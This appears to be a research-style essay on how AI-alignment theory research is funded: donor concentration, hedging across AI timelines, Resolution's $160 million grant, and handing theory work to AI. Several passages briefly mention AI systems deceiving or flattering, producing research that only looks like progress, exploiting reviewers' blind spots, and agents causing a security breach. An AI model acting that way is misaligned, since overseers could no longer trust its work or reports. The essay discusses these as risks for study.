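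The next year, GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on how to respond to smaller donors. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three approaches:

- Good Ventures could wait and fill whatever gaps remained, but other donors would then have little reason to give.
- It could match their gifts, but they would then control how much it spent and where.
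- It could pay a fixed share, which would leave their incentives alone but might leave some good work unfunded.

GiveWell chose a fixed share of 50% for good opportunities and 100% for the most valuable ones, then dropped the approach in 2016. In the example above, if a large funder promised 15 to theory regardless of what others did, the theory donor's 20 would raise the total to 35.

Fixed shares work less well over several years. Suppose the large funder pays half of the remaining gap each year, and unmet needs carry over. An outside gift of 100 saves it 50 in the first year, 25 in the second and 12.5 in the third, so after three years the gift has raised total funding by only 12.5. This matters less when a need expires. If a theorist takes another job after going a year without a salary, nobody can fill that gap later.

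In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), the economist Nageeb Ali suggested that other donors might need a couple of years to realize that a large funder was canceling out their gifts. A field could therefore appear to have a healthy range of funders until the smaller ones gave up.

### Conditions for a real hedge

Funders with the same beliefs can still hedge as a group if their values differ. A donor who values understanding minds for its own sake may keep funding agent foundations even after concluding that transformative AI is three years away. If funders share both beliefs and values, adding more of them does little to change the mix of research.

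A variety of funders is a better hedge if their money also comes from independent sources. FTX's collapse showed how quickly a large source can disappear. Theory faces a further risk when donors' wealth comes from AI companies. If timelines turn out to be long because AI progress disappoints, AI shares will probably fall, and donors who own them will have less to give just when theory has the most time to produce results. A donor with the same beliefs whose money comes from farmland or insurance would be a better hedge.

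Having several funders is a weaker hedge if the same people decide how the money is spent. Ten foundations that rely on the same three advisers have at most three independent opinions about a theory proposal. Those advisers may also read the same forecasts and change their minds at about the same time.

Even with independent donors and judges, a variety of funders works as a hedge only if donations to theory don't merely replace what large funders would have given. This requires either that large funders commit to a share in advance or that the donors who favor theory give more than the large funders would have.

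Finally, the support has to last until the research produces results. Suppose a program needs fifteen years of funding, and its only funder has a 90% chance of continuing each year. The funding then has about a 21% chance of lasting (0.9^15). With four such funders, each able to pay for the whole program and each deciding independently whether to continue, the chance that at least one lasts is about 60%. This benefit doesn't require them to disagree about timelines. But if they all leave when timelines shorten, the chance falls toward 21%.

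### Counting funders by size

A simple count of funders can mislead when one is much larger than the rest. A better measure is the effective number of funders, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of the money. For four funders with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, it is

1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4.

Money in that field is about as concentrated as if 2.4 equal funders supplied it. Four equal funders would score 4.

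The effective number of funders depends on whose shares are counted. If the 60% and the 20% come from the same donor, the shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, and the effective number drops to 1.5. The same calculation can use the share of money that each evaluator directs. It is also worth repeating the calculation for theory alone, because a field with many funders may have only one that pays for long-horizon research. The number measures only concentration, not whether the funders think differently or would keep funding the work for fifteen years.

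### The case for theory when timelines are short

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) disputes the two-world model's assumption that theory is worthless if timelines are short. Nesov argues that the first AIs to do research will need directions, and that people can give them an unfinished agenda even if humans would have needed decades to complete it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. Nesov therefore thinks partial progress in agent foundations and decision theory is valuable even to someone who gives long timelines almost no weight.

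Suppose a theory program needs fifteen years of human work, and the median date for transformative AI is five years away, with the same chance of arrival each year. The program has a 12.5% chance of finishing in time. If AI takes over the research after three years and works ten times as fast, the remaining twelve years of work take 1.2 years, and the chance rises to 56%. If AI can speed up only half of the remaining work, the program takes 9.6 years in total and the chance is 26%.

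These figures are generous, because AI that can finish a research program in a year may itself be close to transformative. Handing the work to AI helps only if AI becomes good at theory early enough for its results to be useful.

AI's progress in mathematics has made the fast version much more believable. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, appeared during a ten-day period in November. Machine checking also removes an obstacle raised in *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, where a participant thought AI would be useful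 for theory about agents that trust their successors if it were less prone to inventing fake proofs.

Theory also involves deciding what to prove. Resolution, the new organization that plans to automate much of its alignment research, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* considers many problems in agent foundations either intractable or ill-defined. For example, a theory of decisions may need to describe what would happen if an agent's program returned an answer it logically can't return. Somebody has to work out what that means before an AI can prove anything about it.

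People doing this research have had mixed results with AI. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, a theorist found language models good at locating known facts and writing code but "almost always useless" for anything new. Tests of the latest models had just begun, and AI has since advanced a great deal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) turns alignment questions into precise open problems to draw mathematicians into the field, and AI could work on the same problems.

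A funder who accepts Nesov's argument should therefore pay people to find good definitions and state problems clearly, and leave many of the proofs to AI. Even a theorist who never finishes a research program could make it much easier to hand over to AI.

### Objections to handing theory to AI

Replying to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to run the agenda. If AI companies' leaders don't respect a line of theory, their AI researchers are unlikely to work on it. John Wentworth replied that outsiders could use public models for their own research. Lucas Teixeira doubted that outsiders could keep up, because companies own most of the computing power and may keep more of it for themselves. Resolution now expects some of the strongest models to stay unavailable to the public for significant periods, which strengthens Teixeira's objection. Donors may have to pay for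 computing power and security as well as theorists.

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Money and effort spent on theory can't go to urgent safety work or policy, and a mistaken agenda could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. In the two-world model, a funder who is certain that timelines are short should give theory 1 unit out of 100 if it is a tenth as useful as near-term work, and 20 if it is half as useful. Nesov's argument gives this funder a reason to spend something on theory, but the amount depends heavily on how much an unfinished agenda helps.

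In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen gives faster research with AI as one reason for joining the team, but isn't sure how much AI will help. Gillen expects agent foundations work, like most AI safety work, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether human ideas help AI agents do alignment research. The agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. In 30 runs they started from an experienced researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results.

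This is only weak evidence against Nesov. Benchmarks could score every attempt, which they can't do for a new definition of agency. Both groups of agents also read the existing human research before they started, so the experiment didn't show that they could do without it.

For theory, the larger worry is that people won't notice when the AI is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear standards of success. Deciding which research directions deserve resources is a fuzzy task, and human judgment about such tasks can be systematically wrong. AI trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

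AI systems that do research may also make the same mistakes if they share training data or are copies of the same model. If twenty funders pay for theory done by the same few models, one hidden error could ruin most of their projects. This strengthens the case for keeping some human theorists, who can also develop ideas without AI.

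## Whether today's funders hedge in practice

A theorist looking for money in late 2026 can approach about ten funders, each with its own evaluators and rules, but far fewer independent donors fund them. In 2025 and 2026, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz supplied nearly all the agent foundations money that outsiders can trace, with Moskovitz supplying most of it in 2026.

The table compares the funders, using the same narrow and broad counts of theory as before.

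| Funder | Who decides | Typical grant | Usual length | Theory share (narrow / broad) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A staff grantmaker and usually one approver | Varies, up to $160 million | Two or three years for some large grants | No public count | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) | Temporary recommenders | About $386,000 in 2025 | One grant, no promised renewal | 3.3% / 10.7% | Tallinn 54%, Moskovitz 46% |
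| Long-Term Future Fund (2022–2023, now closed) | Part-time managers | About $37,000 | Six months for theorists | 9% / 18% | Open Philanthropy, small donors, Tallinn |
| Transformative AI Fund | A full-time manager | $10,000 to $150,000 | Varies | Too new to count | Long-Term Future Fund's balance |
| Manifund regranting (2025) | Individual regrantors | About $14,000 | One grant | 7% / 8% | Private donors |
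| Schmidt Sciences (2025) | Staff and outside reviewers | About $370,000 | Up to three years | 0% / 11% of projects | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| AI Safety Fund (second round) | Evaluators, now under the Frontier Model Forum | About $473,000 | Up to one year | None | AI companies and philanthropic partners |
| Future of Life Institute doctoral fellowships | The institute | $210,000 plus tuition | Five years | Hard to classify | Private donors |
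| Cooperative AI Foundation (2021–2025) | Staff and outside reviewers | About £150,000 | Up to two years | 17% / 32% | Macroscopic Ventures |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators whom donors choose | No count yet | One round at a time | No count yet | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Funders that make longer grants don't tend to support more theory. The Future of Life Institute pays students for five years, but most of the work it lists is about current language models. The Long-Term Future Fund paid theorists for six months at a time but gave theory a larger share than either Schmidt Sciences or the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

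### Where the money comes from

Tallinn's money reaches grantees through many organizations. Besides paying for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* (2021). That equals more than two thirds of the total value of the grants in the same report. In 2024 he gave $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 to Longview and $90,000 to Manifund, though part of this may have paid for staff instead of grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund then planned to give about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn was already the largest planned donor.

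Moskovitz's money is spread just as widely. He and Tuna fund Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which supplied over 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. He also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Schmidt Sciences has helped fund the AI Safety Fund, the UK government's Alignment Project and the Cooperative AI Foundation's latest funding call.

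To show how much these links matter, the table gives the effective number of funders both by organization and by original donor.

| Grants counted | By organization | By original donor |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety, 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| All AI safety, 2026 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All AI safety, 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Narrow theory, 2025 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Narrow theory, 2026 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
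| Broad theory plus Resolution's guaranteed money, 2026 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 2026 figures for all AI safety are based on assumed funding of $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $100 million from Macroscopic and $108 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Schmidt Sciences combined. Some of these amounts are plans or guesses. The 2025 figure is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at over $400 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Using the higher number lowers the result only from 1.9 to 1.8.

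Tracing money to its original donors hardly changes the result for the whole field, because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the other funders. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for much of the apparent improvement since 2025, but the $250 million attributed to it is a guess and may go mostly to near-term work.

The narrow theory figures cover only funders whose grants can be sorted. For 2025 these are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund's regrantors and Richard Ngo's personal donations. For 2026 only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is available, and its score by donor is slightly above 1 because Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave. Coefficient Giving may have made small theory grants that would change these numbers, but they would probably make theory even more dependent on Moskovitz.

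### A second donor who added little

Four agent foundations grantees are on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for both 2025 and 2026: the Eisenstat program, James Payor, AFFINE and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. Their grants in those two years show what happened when Moskovitz joined.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $1,124,000 | $155,000 |
| Moskovitz | $0 | $881,000 |
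| **Total for the four** | **$1,124,000** | **$1,036,000** |

Moskovitz, a new donor, gave the four theory grantees $881,000, but they ended up with 8% less than before. Tallinn gave them less, while his total giving in the main round stayed at roughly $34 million to $35 million, so the difference went to other projects he wanted to fund. Moskovitz's grants seem to have crowded out Tallinn's almost completely.

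The four may have needed only about $1 million between them, in which case extra money would have done little good. Not all of Moskovitz's theory money replaced Tallinn's, since Dovetail received $1 million from Moskovitz and wasn't on the 2025 list.

The same figures show that the two donors can replace each other's funding. Tallinn gave the whole narrow theory group $1.88 million in 2025, and Moskovitz gave it the same amount in 2026. If Moskovitz left, Tallinn could afford to return to his 2025 level, which is ten times what he gives the group now.

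### The same people judge for several funds

Many evaluators have worked for more than one funder:

| Evaluator | Where they have evaluated or approved grants |
|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Long-Term Future Fund, AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Commons |
| Caleb Parikh | Long-Term Future Fund, AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
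| Nate Soares | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Evan Hubinger | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund |
| Thomas Larsen | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund |

Five of these seven are among the seven evaluators *Lightcone Commons* listed as confirmed for its first round. Parikh also advises the Transformative AI Fund. Larsen, who helped write the Long-Term Future Fund's report on 2022 and early 2023, later supplied most of the funding for theory in Manifund's 2025 cycle.

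Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working for Open Philanthropy, then its largest donor. Bergal and colleagues told readers that the fund's decision on an application did not indicate the applicant's chances at Open Philanthropy. The two funders made separate decisions, but Bergal's judgment could affect both.

The overlap arises partly because the profession is small. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Hazell moved from Coefficient Giving to the Astralis Foundation, and Lowe Lundin moved from Astralis to the Transformative AI Fund. If the 30 to 60 grantmakers directed the roughly $1.8 billion expected in 2026, each would be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million.

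At that scale, small theory grants take too much of a grantmaker's time. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. To spend $30 million on theory groups at $235,000 each, that person would have to make 128 grants, or more than two a week. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving and wants to recruit grantmakers, but other funders also told it that they were short of staff.

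Even funders with separate staff often choose the same recipients. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI. The AI Safety Fund has also backed it. FAR.AI may well deserve all this support, but four funders hedge less by backing the same group than by backing different ones.

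Shared evaluators don't always agree. In one 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track gave PIBBSS about $1 million, while its Main Track gave $12,000. Coefficient Giving has also made it easier for individual staff to act on their own views. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

At least one new grantmaker, whom a private donor brought into Lightcone Commons, is deliberately preparing for the possibility that there will be more time for ambitious theory than people expect. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, which the grantmaker wrote anonymously, describes a plan to fund theory ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems. The grantmaker mostly avoids funding interpretability, tests of dangerous abilities, and control, which tries to keep an AI from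 doing harm even if its goals are bad. In their experience, large sums go to prestigious projects while many of the best cheap ones get nothing.

Hedging requires this kind of disagreement, but most of this grantmaker's grants will be under $50,000. Ten grants of that size would total less than a quarter of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the narrow theory group in 2026.

### If AI shares fall

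Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share listings.

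Several existing donors have similar financial exposure to AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, and the OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI. Four of the AI Safety Fund's eight named backers are AI companies.

This matters most for long-horizon research, because a fall in AI shares may come with longer timelines. Suppose a donor gives $100 million a year, 10% of it to theory. AI shares then crash, the donor's giving drops by 70%, and the donor responds to longer timelines by tripling the percentage going to theory to 30%. Theory now gets $9 million, less than the $10 million it got before the crash.

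Tallinn has defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He says he gives more as his wealth grows, and that his money is needed more if AI progresses quickly. That is a good argument for near-term work, which becomes more urgent when AI companies do well. But fifteen-year research programs become less useful then, because they have less time to finish. Tallinn also wants governments to impose speed limits on AI. If they did, theorists would gain time, but Tallinn's AI investments would probably lose value.

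A crash wouldn't always mean longer timelines. Investors could lose money because competition drove prices down or companies borrowed too much, while the models kept improving. In that case, near-term safety work would lose funding when it was most urgent. Either way, many donors would have to cut their giving at about the same time.

A donor could reduce this risk by selling some AI shares now and keeping the money in bonds or other assets that don't depend on AI, as a reserve for funding theory. The donor would give up some of the gain if AI shares kept rising. None of the large donors has announced such a reserve.

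Some money is already less exposed. The Frontier Model Forum lists two foundations that draw on older computing fortunes, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, as partners in the AI Safety Fund. But that fund pays only for work on current models.

Government money is more useful to theorists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists British, Canadian and Australian public bodies among the partners in the £27 million Alignment Project. The project funds a team of economists who will use incentive theory to study how to design rules around AI systems. However, it judged applicants partly on "actionability", which is easier to show for research that companies can soon use.

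### What happened to three theory groups

If several funders make long research programs safer, a second funder should appear when one leaves. The records of three groups give a rough test:

| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 from Manifund regrantors, out of about $600,000 in total | $343,000 from Tallinn | $276,000 from Tallinn, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge | $829,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of which $316,000 was a matching pledge; merged into Resolution |
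| Vanessa Kosoy and CORAL | $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for half of a two-year stipend; MIRI paid the rest | Two-year stipend continued | $140,000 from Tallinn | No grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list |
| Eisenstat program | No grant on the lists examined here | $103,000 from Tallinn | $593,000 from Tallinn | $435,000 from Moskovitz and $65,000 from Tallinn |

Timaeus did best. Manifund's regrantors provided its early funding, Tallinn's support kept it going, and Coefficient Giving then funded Resolution, the organization Timaeus joined. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* notes that Resolution has made Timaeus's mathematical approach an explicit part of its program. But Timaeus could test its theory on real neural networks within a couple of years, so its funders didn't have to wait fifteen years for evidence.

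Kosoy's research is more abstract. Kosoy's stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI was due to end around the time Tallinn's 2025 grant was decided, so a new funder did step in. In 2026, CORAL was no longer on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed. CORAL may have found money elsewhere or not needed more.

Moskovitz replaced most of what Tallinn had been giving to the Eisenstat program. But both donors were in the same round and could draw on the same recommenders, so the program could have lost both at once if those recommenders had lost interest in it.

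All three groups found another source of money at least once, but they appear here because they received enough grants to leave a record. Theorists who lost their funding and took ordinary jobs mostly left none, so the real rate of replacement must be lower than three out of three. Only four of the 21 conceptual grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2022 and early 2023 have a known link to later theory funding through Tallinn's programs.

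A funder can also lose patience with slow research while continuing to fund the field. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Joe Collman $35,000, its third grant to him, for conceptual work on having AI systems debate each other. As Bergal and colleagues explain, fund manager Adam Gleave thought Collman had produced valuable insights, including a new problem with the debate method, but hesitated because Collman had little tangible output after several years. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt, since high-risk research often starts slowly, but planned to weigh concrete output more heavily at any renewal.

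### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is strong evidence that large funders pay for theory too. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

The base alone is 19 times the $5.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the narrow theory group through its rounds from 2022 to 2026, and almost seven times the broad total. It would fund 460 theory groups for a year at $235,000 each.

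Resolution's founders come from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute team that ran the Alignment Project. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, they want reasons to believe that its good behavior in tests will carry over to situations people can't easily control. One route is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior acceptably rare if training runs long enough on enough data.

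Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. For example, it might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both AI systems in a debate. The proof would be little help if ordinary training never found that strategy, so Resolution also needs a theory of what neural networks learn.

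AI is supposed to do much of this work. Proofs help because they give researchers a way besides experiments to catch AI-generated research that only looks like progress. Resolution also wants its research areas, including agent foundations, under one organization so that ideas spread faster. If separate groups exchange results every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only six exchanges.

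Resolution is therefore making a large bet that theory will produce useful results soon. It thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years and hopes to influence the most advanced models in the next two or three. Someone who expected theory to take fifteen years, with or without AI's help, would have little reason to hire 40 to 80 people this quickly. If Resolution employed 60 people at $600,000 each per year, including computing costs, the base grant would last three years.

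Coefficient Giving has supported theory of this kind before. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records $1.25 million over two years for the center, which wanted techniques that would work in existing systems and scale to future ones. Open Philanthropy also included theoretical approaches among the 21 research directions in its 2025 call. More recently, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the money 12 days after first discussing the institute with Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman.

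The funders differ more in the kind of theory they support than in whether they support it. Coefficient Giving's known grants tend to go to organizations that can use millions of dollars, for theory that might soon affect real systems. Small funders are still the main visible supporters of people like Kosoy and Payor, who work on more abstract questions in small groups.

Resolution could help these people directly, because its base grant includes a small budget for outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. If that budget were 1% of the base grant, it would be $1.08 million, about half of what the narrow theory group received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. Resolution's staff would then join the few people who judge theory grants. Several of the staff have already helped run the Alignment Project.

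Resolution could also make the field less varied. It wants to hire experienced theorists, and concedes that this may make it harder for other groups to find founders and for beginners to find mentors. Its research directors will have substantial freedom to choose questions and staff, which should preserve some disagreement. But for now Coefficient Giving is their only funder, and if it lost confidence in Resolution, every team could lose its money at once.

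### Does the variety protect theory?

Tallinn's cuts in 2026 are the best evidence that the field hedges in practice. His support for the narrow theory group fell by 90%, yet the group's total funding rose by 10% because it had another donor. Nobody had to persuade most of the field's funders that agent foundations was worthwhile. The work also has a few evaluators who understand it, a new grantmaker who wants to prepare for longer timelines, and some government money that wouldn't vanish in a stock market crash.

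Large funders can also hedge internally. Coefficient Giving set up a separate team to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams are organized by subject and are meant to hedge across timelines. If this works, the field can hedge without having many funders with different forecasts.

But nothing in the record shows that Tallinn cut his theory grants because he had changed his mind about timelines. Theory's funders haven't yet been tested by new evidence that convinces Tallinn, Moskovitz and their shared evaluators at the same time that fifteen-year research is too slow. If that happened, small donors couldn't easily replace the two men's money. Without Moskovitz and Tallinn, the recent narrow theory grants that can be traced total $235,000, from Manifund's regrantors and Ngo, which is as much as the average theory group received in 2025.

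So the present variety of funders protects theorists fairly well if one donor loses interest, but only weakly if most donors make the same mistake about timelines. Better protection wouldn't cost much. Maintaining the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 level of support for the whole narrow group over fifteen years would cost about $31 million, less than a third of Resolution's base grant. A single donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could promise that amount in advance.
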